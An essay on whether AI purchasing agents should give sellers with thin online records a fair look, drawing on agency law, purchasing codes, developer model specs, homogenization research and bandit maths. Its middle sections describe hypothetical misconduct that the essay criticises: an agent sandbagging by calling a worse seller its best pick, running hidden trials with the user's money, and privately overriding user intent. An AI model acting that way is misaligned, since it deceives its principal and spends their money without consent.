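# Should an AI purchasing agent give sellers with little online data a fair look, or serve only its user?

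## The question, and three things a fair look can mean

A purchasing agent is an AI system that searches for, compares, contacts or pays sellers on a user's behalf. It relies largely on what it can read online, such as listings, prices and reviews. Some good sellers have very little online data, and an agent may pass them over even though no one decided it should. Does the agent owe those sellers anything, or is its only duty to its user?

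A household has a leak under the kitchen sink and asks its agent to find a plumber. Plumber A has 400 rated jobs online, 372 of them (93%) good. Plumber B has four rated jobs, all good. Plumber C has a licence and no reviews. B and C are thin-record sellers, meaning sellers with few or no reviews, ratings or other online data, however good or bad they really are.

The household is the agent's principal, a term from the law of agency for the person an agent acts for. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for people on both sides of a simulated market, where some AI agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. In the household's case, only the buyer has an agent. The three plumbers are third parties, people the agent affects but does not act for.

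### From the leak to the plumber

Existing services handle different parts of a purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* describes a tool that asks clarifying questions, researches across the internet and returns a buyer's guide. With "Have AI check pricing", Google takes a form from the user, phones several nearby providers and emails their quotes in about 30 minutes, but makes no booking. The agents that Bansal and colleagues built search, exchange messages, accept a proposal and pay. A full purchase has five stages: search, shortlist, contact, comparison and choice. A plumber can be eliminated at any stage and is seldom reconsidered later.

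At the search stage, the agent turns the request into queries and gets back a list that someone else has ranked. Google tells businesses that its local results depend mainly on relevance, distance and prominence. Prominence depends partly on how many websites link to a business and how many reviews it has. Complete business details also help a business appear. An agent that starts from such a list therefore favors A before it has evaluated any seller. If C has no business profile, it may not be on the list at all.

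The next stage is the shortlist, the few sellers an agent compares closely before it chooses or reports back. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Assistants Are Choosing Local Businesses For Your Customers* that AI assistants already cut local searches to a few names before the customer reaches any website. The Small Business Commissioner's *Agentic Commerce*, a British official's notes of a discussion with people in the trade, forecasts that the shortlist will probably have one to three names. With three places to fill, a crude filter such as "at least 20 reviews" removes B and C before the agent reads anything about either.

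The agent may then ask the remaining sellers about price and availability. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI*, Google picks the businesses it phones from its traditional local rankings, so the same ranking counts a second time. Google does not place these calls in five US states, and any business can opt out of them. A plumber who works alone may also be on a job when the phone rings. Jobber, which sells software to home service businesses, surveyed over 1,000 US owners for its 2026 *Home Service Trends Report*. It found that 20% replied to new enquiries within an hour and another 60% on the same day, and that higher-earning firms were quicker. Those figures cover enquiries of every kind, and phone calls may be answered faster, but an agent that gives up after half an hour will tend to hear from firms with office staff.

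*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that when AI shopping agents compare offers, they respond to price, ratings and reviews in the expected directions, but how strongly varies widely between models. How much B's four good ratings count may therefore depend on which model the household uses. C's problem is the empty field, which a carelessly written program can treat as a zero. A licence could fill part of the gap, if the agent gives it weight. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) found that human customers on a large home improvement platform responded more to a professional's reviews than to a licence the platform had verified.

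Finally, the agent chooses a plumber or recommends one and lets the household choose. If A and B look about equal, breaking the tie by number of reviews gives A the job every time. Convenience can also favor A. Southern (2026) reported in *Google AI Mode Adds Booking & Quote Links For Home Services* that Google's AI Mode, its conversational search, began linking home-service searches to booking and quote pages in November 2026. According to Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Home Services Booking Integration*, the partners include Angi, Thumbtack, Housecall and Jobber. A plumber who uses no partner service presumably gets no link.

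### Why a good plumber can have a thin record

The most obvious reason for having little online data is that the business is new. Every seller, including A, starts with no record. Ranking a newcomer fairly is difficult when the ranking depends on past data it does not have, a problem called cold start. Where buyers follow ratings, the problem persists for B because a seller with few ratings gets fewer jobs through which to earn more.

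Other plumbers have worked for decades without needing the internet. ElectricalDirect, a British retailer, commissioned a survey of 500 tradespeople, and HVP Magazine reported that 58% of the plumbers relied mainly or only on word of mouth, 63% had no website and 74% used no social media. The survey seems to date from 2022, when Construction View Online's *87% of UK Electricians Don’t Know How to Effectively Market their Business* (2022) carried similar figures for electricians. The sample covered several trades, so it can't have included very many plumbers, and the percentages are rough. In Jobber's American survey, too, 59% of owners named referrals as a top source of work. The same share named repeat customers, and 20% named Google Search.

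Older firms can even have a thinner online presence than newer ones. *Small Business Digital Presence* (2025), a survey of 2,478 firms by the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, found that 66% of firms two to four years old actively used Google's business profile or maps, but only 48% of those in business for eleven years or more. About one firm in ten used no digital channel, and 55% of those said that digital tools were not relevant to their customers or business model. They may well be right. In Jobber's survey, 72% of firms were steadily booked and a further 8% were turning work away. A plumber who gets enough work through referrals has little reason to seek reviews and loses little when an agent overlooks them. The newer firms have more at stake, because over 40% of them had open slots or trouble filling their calendars.

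Lacking a website is common among the smallest firms, though far from universal outside the British survey. In the United States, *Small Business and Technology* (2025), from the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), found that 82% of small employers had websites, compared with 75% of those with one to nine employees. The share was 66% among owners with no employees, based on only 35 answers. Websites can also omit details a buyer needs. Jobber found that 43% of home-service businesses do not clearly list their service areas on their sites, so an agent looking for a plumber who covers a particular street may find nothing to confirm that B does.

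Most customers never write a review, and how many do depends partly on whether anybody asks. In October 2019 Steam, a large video game store, began to prompt players for reviews, and the store's daily total rose from about 17,000 to about 70,000. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, examined 21.6 million of these reviews around the point where the prompt appears, at roughly three hours of play. After the change, review counts just above that point were 4.25 times those just below. The prompt also raised the share of positive reviews, with a relative gain of 6.6 percentage points. Reviewing a game takes a click or two and reviewing a plumber takes more, so the numbers will not carry over, but the same mechanism should apply. Some of A's 400 ratings may exist because a platform repeatedly asked customers for them, and B may have few ratings partly because B never liked to ask.

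None of this shows that B or C is good. A record can also be thin because customers stay away, or because a plumber with a bad reputation has registered a new business name. Either record can look exactly like an honest beginner's.

### Three levels of a fair look

Giving B "a fair look" can mean any of three things, which differ in how much the household gives up. To compare them, let V be the agent's best estimate of what hiring a given plumber is worth to the household, after accounting for the price and the risk of a bad repair.

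**Consideration** means that the agent finds the seller, reads what information there is and, where useful, makes contact. For C this could mean checking a public licence register and telephoning. Provided the agent judges soundly, adding B and C cannot lower the expected value of the hire, because A is still available. The value may well be higher if B is free this evening or charges less. Consideration can take time, though, and another half hour matters a great deal when water is coming through the ceiling, but hardly at all with a slow drip. Each request for a quote also takes up a few minutes of a plumber's time, which is wasted if the request could never lead to a job.

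**Neutral evaluation** means that the agent treats missing data as uncertainty, not as a sign of bad quality. Ranking B first because 100% beats 93% would misread B's four ratings as badly as marking B down for having 396 fewer than A. Instead, the agent starts from the typical quality of plumbers, or of licensed plumbers in C's case, and adjusts its estimate by as much as each rating justifies. A may still fairly come first. The agent may also count a real reason for suspicion, such as having only four ratings after ten years on a platform that prompts every customer for one, but not the lack of data itself. In expectation, this doesn't leave the household worse off, because it replaces a distorted V with a better one. In a particular case, the agent can still have sound reasons for hiring B and the household can end up with a flooded kitchen.

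**A subsidised trial** goes further. The agent sometimes chooses the seller with little data even though another looks better for this user, so an expected loss to the user is part of the definition. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 200 dollars for A and 185 for B. Sending B then costs the household 15 dollars in expectation. If the agent did this for one household in twenty, the average cost would be 75 cents per household, but the one household would still bear the whole 15 dollars. The gain would go to B and to later customers, who could read a fifth rating.

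Decision theorists describe the choice behind such trials as one between exploitation, which is choosing what looks best now, and exploration, which is choosing something less known in order to learn about it. Exploration can be in the user's own interest. A household that expects years of leaks may do well to try B once on a small job, because it will use what it learns. V should include this benefit. A trial is subsidised only if B is still the worse choice for the household after the agent has counted everything the household gains from learning about B.

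### The two positions

One position is that the agent should serve only its user. The household chose an agent to act on its behalf, and the money is its own. Nobody authorised the agent to give any of it to strangers, even deserving ones. If the town gains from B getting a start, then the town, the platform or B (through a lower price) can pay for that start openly. A hidden trial is worse than an open one because the household would believe it had received the best choice for itself and couldn't find out otherwise. If the agent also served sellers' interests, outsiders would have a reason to lobby for favourable treatment, and the sellers who learn to present themselves as neglected may not be the ones who are good at plumbing.

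The opposite position is that agents owe sellers a fair chance. If one person picks the familiar plumber, B can look for work next door, but if a handful of AI systems choose for most of the street by much the same rule, B may have nowhere else to look. Small firms "could become invisible" in such markets, according to notes from the Small Business Commissioner. On this view, an agent with that much influence over who gets work has some of the duties of a gatekeeper, whoever its principal is. Another argument is reciprocity. A has 400 ratings because somebody once hired A with none, and a household that relies on those ratings but refuses ever to be anyone's early customer is taking advantage of the risks other people took.

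Both sides can agree that the agent should find B and C and read their records without prejudice. Even someone who cares only about the household should want this, since one of them may be the better or cheaper plumber. The two sides disagree about the 15 dollars and about smaller sacrifices of the same kind, such as waiting an extra hour for C to call back when the household would rather have the leak fixed.

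## What a buyer's agent owes the buyer and what it owes sellers

The 15 dollars that a subsidised trial costs belong to the household. People have long hired others to spend their money, so courts and professional bodies have worked out much of what a buyer's agent may do. AI developers have begun to write similar rules for their models. Under these rules, the agent puts the client first and owes sellers little beyond honest dealing, though some codes add courtesy and an open mind.

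### Agency law

American lawyers usually look up the law of agency in a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law that courts often follow although it is not legislation. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person (the principal) shows that another (the agent) is to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of its own.

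A computer program cannot be an agent in this sense. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook, applies the term to people and organisations but not to machines or software, even when they act as intermediaries. The household's software therefore has no legal duties to anyone. Any duties fall on the people and companies around it, and it isn't settled which ones. A concierge firm that promises to find the household a plumber, and uses software to do so, is probably the household's agent. If a developer sells access to a general-purpose model under terms that disclaim any such role, a court might treat it as the supplier of a tool.

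Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, and Deven Desai, a law professor, argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that agency law is still a good guide for designing these systems. Computer scientists have worked hard on making AI systems do what their users mean, but Riedl and Desai think they have neglected loyalty and the position of third parties, which are both central to agency law. They say this neglect can cause problems in AI shopping agents. So it helps to ask what the law would expect if the household had paid a person to find the plumber.

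The agent's main duty is loyalty. According to a bar-exam guide from Varsity Tutors, section 8.01 of the Restatement requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.02 adds that the agent may not take a material benefit from its position without the principal's consent. The agent would break this rule by taking a commission from A or B for steering work to that seller, unless the household had agreed to it.

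According to a comment to section 1.01, which the online course provider Sophia quotes, an agent may not, without consent, use the principal's property or the agent's own position "for the agent's own purposes or for the benefit of another." This applies to a subsidised trial even though it involves no commission and the motive may be generous. An agent that sends B to give him a start, or to produce a fifth rating for later customers, is using its position for the benefit of another. Exploration that benefits the household can be loyal, because the household is the principal.

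A buyer's agent may try out a seller it expects to be worse value only if the buyer gives informed consent. Under section 8.06, conduct that would otherwise be disloyal is permissible if the principal agrees to it, the agent acts in good faith, and the agent discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The consent must concern a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction that both sides could expect in the ordinary course of the work. A line in the terms of service saying that recommendations "may reflect a range of factors" would probably fail this test. A notice would be much more likely to pass if it disclosed that the agent sometimes sends a newer plumber, that it expects such a hire to be slightly worse value for the household, and roughly how much worse.

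Besides loyalty, *Chapter 3-13 Agency Actions*, from a US guide for litigators, lists an agent's duties of care, obedience and full disclosure of material information. These bear on the less demanding levels of a fair look. A careful buyer doesn't stop at the first name on a list if two minutes of checking could turn up a better one, so the duty of care supports considering B and C for as long as further searching is worth the household's time. Care also requires neutral evaluation, because reading C's blank field as a zero is a mistake about C. Obedience can work against a fair look. If the household asks for plumbers with at least 100 reviews, the agent has to respect that, though its duty to disclose may require it to mention that the filter removed a licensed plumber who is free tonight.

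The agent owes all these duties to the household. If it carelessly overlooks C and the household is content with A, C has no claim under agency law. Under Section 7.02 of the Restatement, an agent's failure toward its principal does not by itself give a third party a claim. The third party must show that the agent broke a duty owed directly to the third party. The only such duties here are those that everyone owes to everyone else. For example, the agent may not tell B that A quoted 120 dollars when A quoted 180, or tell the household that C is unlicensed when the public register shows a licence.

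Some anti-discrimination law also applies to buyers. A US statute of 1866, now 42 U.S.C. § 1981, gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race, and sellers can use it against buyers. In *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), a Black-owned company had sued a cable operator that declined to carry its television channels. The Supreme Court held that such a seller must show that race was a but-for cause of the refusal, meaning that the buyer would not have refused without it. A short record is not a protected characteristic, and the statute covers only intentional discrimination, so a plumber would find it difficult to win even if a review threshold happened to exclude more minority-owned firms.

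### Professional codes

Real estate agents who belong to the US National Association of Realtors must protect and promote their client's interests. Article 1 of the association's code of ethics calls this obligation "primary" but also requires them to treat all parties honestly. This wording appears both in the version in force since January 2026, which GAAR's *What's New in NAR's 2026 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice* reproduces, and in the association's *2024 Code of Ethics & Standards of Practice*, which extends the duty of honesty to Realtors who are not acting as anyone's agent. The association has, however, narrowed its members' duties to outsiders in Article 7, which covers payment from more than one party to a deal. According to its *2026 summary of key professional standards changes*, the amendment limits the disclosure and approval requirements to the Realtor's own clients.

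Honesty helps B once the agent contacts him. Suppose the household has settled on A, and the agent phones B only to get a low figure to bargain A down with. B would drive over or spend ten minutes on an estimate for a job he could not get. An honest agent would have to tell him the purpose of the call, and he might reasonably decline. But honesty doesn't help a plumber the agent never calls, and Article 1 contains no duty to look for one. The analogy is also loose. A home buyer can walk through the house before buying it, but the household can't inspect a repair that hasn't been made yet, so the record matters much more in hiring a plumber.

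Purchasing managers are a closer match, since they choose among suppliers every day. For much of the twentieth century, the American National Association of Purchasing Agents, now the Institute for Supply Management, told members in its code to consider their company's interests first. It also told them to buy without prejudice and, so far as conditions permitted, to receive anyone who called on legitimate business promptly and courteously. In its 1992 standards, the association asked members to be courteous and impartial toward suppliers in every phase of purchasing.

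The purchasing code's phrase "without prejudice" comes close to requiring neutral evaluation. US federal procurement rules go further and forbid officials to rate a firm higher or lower for having no record of past performance. The purchasing code does not support trying out new suppliers at the employer's expense, because the same clause also directs buyers to get the greatest value for each dollar. A company may still give a new supplier a small order to avoid depending on one firm, but it does so for its own benefit.

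The rule about callers is harder to apply to an AI purchasing agent. A salesman could go to a purchasing department and wait in the lobby, but an AI agent has no office to visit, and C may have no way of learning that the household is looking. The nearest equivalent would be a channel where any seller could submit a licence number, a service area and this week's free hours, with an assurance that agents will read the entry. Sellers with little online data would then be considered without the agent having to find each of them on its own.

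Purchasing departments also have a selfish reason to be impartial. Suppliers who believe that nobody reads their bids stop bidding, and the company then pays more. A household with one leak has hardly any reputation among suppliers to protect, but a developer whose AI agents phone thousands of plumbers does. If those calls seldom lead to work for small firms, those firms will learn to stop answering.

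### What AI developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It distinguishes principals from people whose interests the model should give weight to, such as third parties in a conversation. When a purchasing agent speaks to a plumber by phone for a household, the household is its principal and the plumber is a third party whose interests it should give weight to.

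A longer passage in the same document, dated January 2026, covers people who are not principals. The model should still care about their wellbeing. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate toward the other side, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation." This resembles the honesty required by the Realtors' Article 1, with consideration added. An agent that follows it would tell B promptly that the job had gone to someone else, so he could take other work, but wouldn't argue B's case to the household.

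The model decides how much weight to give B's interests, and the examples concern people who are present. C is not in the conversation because the agent never contacts it. Askell and colleagues also want the model to be helpful to society and avoid broader harms. Someone could derive a duty to overlooked sellers from that, but it would take considerable further argument.

The rules against a hidden trial are much clearer. When the model helps with a task, Askell and colleagues want it either to help as well as it can or to make plain where it is falling short. They reject "sandbagging", which means deliberately giving a lower-quality response while implying that it is the best available. An agent is sandbagging if it names B as its best choice while estimating that A is worth 15 dollars more to the household. It can avoid this by saying, "A looks slightly better for you, but B is new and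 free today, if you would like to give him a try."

Claude's principals also include the operator, the company that builds a product on the model. The operator might be a marketplace that earns money from plumbers. Askell and colleagues expect the model to follow an operator's instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, even an unstated one, and the user may be unable to see the instruction. A marketplace could tell its agent to show only plumbers with at least 20 reviews, or to reserve one place in five for newcomers. Either rule would affect B more than anything the model inferred about fairness. Operators cannot override certain user entitlements, and the model should not actively deceive users. But this is still looser than agency law, under which an agent for two principals with opposed interests in a deal ordinarily needs the informed consent of both.

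Askell and colleagues also ask for appropriate scepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites. C's homemade page, last updated in 2014, may well qualify, so the agent can sensibly doubt its claim of "best prices in town". But it would be poor reasoning to rate C lower as a plumber because the page looks amateurish, since many established tradespeople have no website at all.

OpenAI revised its rules on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the first of the five values is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach. Another, care, includes attending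 to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. If purchasing counts as a profession with norms, an agent that follows these rules could adopt something like the purchasing managers' impartiality.

OpenAI's position on trials is, if anything, firmer than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a close comparison of the old and new texts, quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it substitutes its own judgment and "privately decides" what a person really wants or what future society should choose. An agent that decided on its own that the town needed more plumbers, and sent B for that reason, would be a small example. OpenAI's *Our approach to the model spec* says more generally that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

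An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" among the company's goals, but one lost plumbing job would hardly count as serious harm. The current text also contains guidance on side effects, but Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved it to the level of rules that a user can explicitly override. Passing B over is also an odd example of a side effect, since the agent has done nothing to him. Calling twenty plumbers about one dripping tap is a better example, because an agent that pursues consideration without limit can burden the people it is supposed to treat fairly.

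The same comparison implies that the model should check with the user when there is a new opportunity the user might want. This rule could help B. A household that asked for "the top-rated plumber" may not know that B, who has four good ratings, can come three hours sooner. If the agent tells the household, it respects their choice and lets them consider B.

Both companies' documents describe intended behavior. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the new text, and Askell and colleagues admit something similar about Claude. A written rule in favor of an open mind is therefore weak evidence that an agent will read C's licence.

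The American consumer group Consumer Reports is working with Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on a project called "loyalty by design", which it describes in *Reflections from the Conference Board AI Leadership Summit*. The partners are drafting principles for how AI agents should disclose incentives, manage conflicts of interest and let users carry their preferences from one agent to another. They also want to evaluate agents against measurable consumer outcomes. None of these is a duty to sellers, although Consumer Reports hopes that agents will broaden choice and strengthen competition.

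Two of the principles could still matter for sellers with thin records. A household that hired C last year and liked the work has information about C that appears nowhere online, and if it can take that history along when it changes agents, the new agent will have it too. The measure of consumer outcomes has a less obvious effect. A trial of B loses this household 15 dollars, but it might be a gain across all the agent's users over several years, since later households can read B's fifth rating. A standard for loyalty has to specify which of these outcomes it measures, because an agent can be loyal to consumers in general while short-changing the household it is working for, which is its principal under agency law.

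### One model choosing for millions

The rules so far treat each purchase separately. Viewed that way, the case for sellers is weak, because B has no grounds to demand that one person stop picking whoever has the most reviews. The argument from scale starts from this concession.

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman developed it in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), mainly with decisions such as hiring and lending in mind. They argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm usually doesn't wrong the person who loses by it. An employer that rejects an applicant because of a quirk in its software has made a poor decision, but the applicant had no right to a perfectly reasoned one and can apply elsewhere. When many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built on the same data, the same quirk can shut the applicant out of a broad range of opportunities for no good reason.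 Creel and Hellman find this systemic exclusion morally troubling, and they suggest introducing some randomness so that the same people don't lose every time.

Suppose 20 households need a plumber this month and each has a 10% chance of choosing B. If they choose independently, the chance that B gets none of the jobs is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. If all 20 instead rely on one rule that has a 10% chance of favoring B, he gets either all 20 jobs or none, and the chance of none is 90%. His expected number of jobs is two in both cases, but he is more than seven times as likely to get no work under the shared rule.

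*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Rishi Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, turns that comparison into a measure of "outcome homogenization", the tendency of the same individuals or groups to get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. The measure is the observed rate at which people fail everywhere, divided by the rate expected if the systems erred independently. With the invented figures above, the ratio is 90 over 12, or roughly 7.4. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably increased this homogenization, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for demographic groups.

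Purchasing agents have much in common, because several products may run on one model and different models read the same few review sites. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* did find that models vary widely in how strongly they respond to ratings and reviews. But if every product drops sellers with fewer than 20 reviews, differences in how the models treat the remaining sellers don't help B.

Plumbing is also probably one of the milder cases. Plumber A can do only one job at a time, so when he is busy the work goes to plumbers further down the list, whereas a song or a video can serve every customer at once. Jobber's survey found that referrals still bring in much of the trade's work, so a plumber whom AI agents never mention is far from shut out of the market. The argument grows stronger as agents handle a larger share of hires, and it would matter sooner in a trade where customers seldom know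 one another.

Creel and Hellman object to exclusion that is both widespread and arbitrary. Dropping C because a program reads an empty field as zero is arbitrary, and so is dropping B because a developer set a filter at 20 without checking whether that threshold predicts good repairs. The argument therefore strongly supports two levels of a fair look, consideration and neutral evaluation, and it gives sellers a reason to complain on their own behalf, which agency law did not. It gives less support to subsidised trials. If an agent reads B's record without prejudice and still estimates that A is better for this household, it has a relevant reason to choose A, and that reason doesn't become arbitrary because many agents act on it.

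A defender of trials could reply that if every agent follows the existing evidence, the cold-start problem becomes permanent, because nobody will produce the evidence that could favor B. If 20 households chose in their own ways, a few would try B for some private reason, and after a year he would have a record. Under the shared rule, he has the same four ratings next year and loses for the same reason. Each decision is sound, but together they preserve B's disadvantage whether or not he is any good. I don't think any appeal to loyalty removes that worry, because the effect on the market is real and the household's agent contributes to it.

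But the remedy doesn't have to cost any household 15 dollars. When A and B look about equal, an agent can choose between them at random instead of by number of reviews. Developers can have their agents search beyond the first page of a ranked list, and can avoid copying one another's filters. These measures spread work among more plumbers while each household still gets what looks like the best choice for it. The argument from scale supports trials only if these measures fail to give newcomers a start.

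It also applies more to the developer than to any one household's agent. No household controls how many others use the same rule, but the company that wrote it controls that number, or at least knows it, and can quickly change the rule for everyone. If influence over who gets work brings duties, the company with that influence should carry them, and it has no obvious right to pass the burden to whichever household uses the agent next.

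### Who may spend the household's money

The most direct objection to the case for trials is that sellers have no claim on the user's money. B may deserve an unprejudiced reading of his record, but that doesn't entitle him to the job. People often turn down competent tradespeople for reasons as slight as a friend's remark, and nobody thinks they owe those tradespeople compensation.

The reciprocity argument, that a household relying on A's ratings should take its own turn as an early customer, was meant to answer this reply. Robert Nozick attacked arguments of this form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, neighbors set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day. Nozick denies that they may demand a day's work from a resident who enjoyed the broadcasts but never agreed to the scheme. The household has a somewhat weaker case than the resident because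 it looks up the ratings on purpose, so it may owe something. But earlier customers contributed only ratings, and many of them hired A simply because he was cheap or nearby. The fitting return is an honest review after the repair, which takes two minutes. An agent could remind the household to write one, and the reminder would be most useful after a job by B or C.

Another reply is that the platform, the state or B himself should pay to get him started. A platform can spread the cost over all its customers, and a state can keep a licence register that agents can read. If B offers 20 dollars off his first few jobs, his value to the household rises from 185 to 205 dollars. That puts him ahead of A, so the household gives up nothing by hiring him.

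This reply is weak because the other party may not act. A platform that sells advertising to A has conflicting interests about B. Discounts are hardest on the newcomers with the least cash. And where an agent searches the open web, there may be no platform, so the developer is the closest equivalent. This gap in public provision gives the developer a reason to fund trials itself, for instance by paying the household the 15 dollars, but it doesn't authorise an agent to fund them with the customer's money.

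Secrecy is a separate objection to trials, and it would stand even if they did a great deal of good. *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), by Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas and colleagues, examines systems that experiment on users autonomously, trying uncertain options to learn from the results. It raises questions about the design of such systems, their effects on users, and the difficulty of applying some of the usual safeguards to them. An ordinary experiment has a start and an end, and someone can review the plan beforehand, but a system that explores all the time has no point at which such a review could happen. The person who receives the uncertain option also has no way of noticing.

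The household that gets B as a hidden trial is in that position. If the repair goes well, it never learns that it took a risk for others, and if the kitchen floods, it blames bad luck. The complaint stands even if the average cost is low, because random selection is as likely to pick tenants with no savings as owners who wouldn't miss the money.

A household could consent by switching on a setting that allows an occasional newcomer on small jobs, up to a stated expected loss. Or the agent could ask each time, giving its estimate for both plumbers and its reason for suggesting B. Asking each time is more respectful but more tiresome, and someone dealing with a leak may not welcome the question. A setting comes close to what section 8.06 of the Restatement requires if it plainly describes the type of job and the likely loss. Either way, the households that volunteer bear the expected loss of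 producing ratings that everyone else can read, an imbalance that economists study as a problem of shared learning.

The same approach works when the sacrifice is time. The agent can ask at the start whether the household minds waiting for C to call back.

Consent would mean little if a developer could hide trials of new sellers inside the agent's estimates. An agent that secretly adds 20 dollars to the value of every new plumber will report that B is the best choice, and its output won't show that the user is giving anything up. The outcome measures that Consumer Reports and Stanford propose could expose this. If households that hire sellers with little online data on an agent's advice regularly do worse than the agent predicted, while households that hire established sellers do not, the agent's estimates favor newcomers and its users have been included in trials they never agreed to.

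## What one buyer's own interest recommends

Spotting a hidden bonus for newcomers, or an unfair deduction for a short record, requires some idea of what an honest estimate would be. For B, that estimate depends on how much evidence four good ratings provide.

### An estimate from four ratings

A plumber's true rate is the share of jobs he does well in the long run. The agent can't observe this rate, so it starts from a prior, its belief about the rate before it reads the plumber's record. A convenient prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), in which a and b behave like counts of good and bad jobs. The expected rate is a / (a + b). To update the prior, the agent adds one to a for each good result and one to b for each bad result (Scully and Terenin, 2025, *The Gittins Index*).

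Suppose that plumbers as a group do 85% of jobs well, and that the agent gives this rate as much weight as 20 observed jobs, so its prior is Beta(17, 3). Suppose also that a bad job costs the household $1,000 in damage and repeat work. With these invented figures, the three plumbers compare as follows.

| Plumber | Good and bad ratings | Belief after reading them | Expected rate | Discount needed to match A |
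|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 372 and 28 | Beta(389, 31) | 92.6% | none |
| B | 4 and 0 | Beta(21, 3) | 87.5% | 51 dollars |
| C | none | Beta(17, 3) | 85.0% | 76 dollars |

A has a hundred times as many ratings as B, but his lead is only about five percentage points. If B quotes over 51 dollars less than A, B is the better choice for the household, and a loyal agent should recommend him even if it gives no weight to fairness. (The trial that costs the household 15 dollars is one where B quotes about 36 dollars less than A.) An agent that drops everyone with fewer than 20 reviews never gets B's quote. If B would have charged 80 dollars less than A, that filter costs the household an expected 29 dollars.

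### Why a 24% chance is not enough

B's record is so short that his true rate could easily be higher than A's, with a chance of about 24% under the beliefs in the table. An agent might therefore use Thompson sampling, a standard learning rule that picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. It would then give B roughly one job in four.

For a household with one leak and two equal quotes, this would be a mistake, because the possible gain is much smaller than the possible loss. A is already close to 100%, so B can't beat him by much. In the 24% of cases where B is better, he leads by about 2.5 points on average, which is worth 25 dollars. In the other 76%, he trails by 7.5 points on average, which costs 75 dollars. Weighting these by their chances gives an expected loss of 51 dollars, the same gap as before.

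B's chance of being better than A can rise even as his expected rate falls. If the agent started from Beta(1, 1), a flat prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, that chance would rise to 31%, but B's expected rate would drop to 83.3% and he would need a discount of 95 dollars. An agent that reported only the chance would make B look more attractive under this prior, even though he would be a worse choice.

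### When trying B pays for itself

The calculation so far ignores what the household might learn from hiring B. Learning has value only if it can change a later choice. One more good job raises B's expected rate from 87.5% to 88%, still well below A's. B would need 17 more good jobs in a row before his expected rate passed A's, and the chance of such a run is about 18%. A household that hires a plumber every three years would need about 50 years to hire him that many times. At equal quotes, then, the household gains nothing by hiring B to learn more about him.

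Even if a single job revealed B's true rate exactly, that knowledge would be worth less than 6 dollars for each later job, so the household would need ten later jobs to earn back the 51 dollars. A plan to use B until his first bad job and then return to A loses money however long it runs. B would do 11.5 jobs on average, the last of them bad. A would do about 0.85 bad jobs over the same number, so the plan adds 0.15 of a bad job, which costs 151 dollars. To gain from exploring at equal quotes, a buyer has to tolerate some mistakes and have a great many jobs to give out, as the manager of several hundred flats might.

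The result changes when A and B are nearly tied. If B always charges 45 dollars less than A, hiring B for the first time costs the household only 6 dollars in expectation, and two good jobs put B ahead. If the household returns to A after any bad job, the trial pays for itself by the fourth repair. The owner of an old house with bad pipes, who is likely to need several repairs, could therefore try B purely out of self-interest.

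Decision theorists call this kind of problem a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The classic solution uses the Gittins index, which Scully and Terenin explain as a way to compare an uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. If the household could also hire a rival plumber whose rate it knew for sure, B's index would be the rival's rate at which the household was indifferent between hiring the rival every time and trying B with the freedom to switch later. The buyer hires whoever has the highest index. This is the best possible policy if the options are independent and each later job counts for a constant fraction of the one before.

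The index is never below the expected rate, and the difference between them is the value of learning, which depends heavily on how many jobs remain. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) tabulates the index for treatments that either succeed or fail, starting from the flat prior. A treatment with four successes in four trials has an expected rate of 0.833. Its index is also 0.833 with one patient left to treat, but 0.924 with 40 left and 0.941 with 80 left.

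Plumber A's expected rate under the same flat prior is 0.928, and after 400 ratings the buyer has little left to learn about him. A buyer with 80 jobs to give out should therefore start with B, but a buyer with 40 should start with A. A Beta(17, 3) prior assumes that plumbers differ less from one another, so the buyer has less to learn about B and would need more jobs to justify starting with him.

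Other work on the index confirms both effects, though some of it assumes that results follow a bell curve. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves that the index never falls as the prior widens, so a less familiar option gets at least as large a bonus. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) notes that the bonus shrinks to zero as the last choice approaches.

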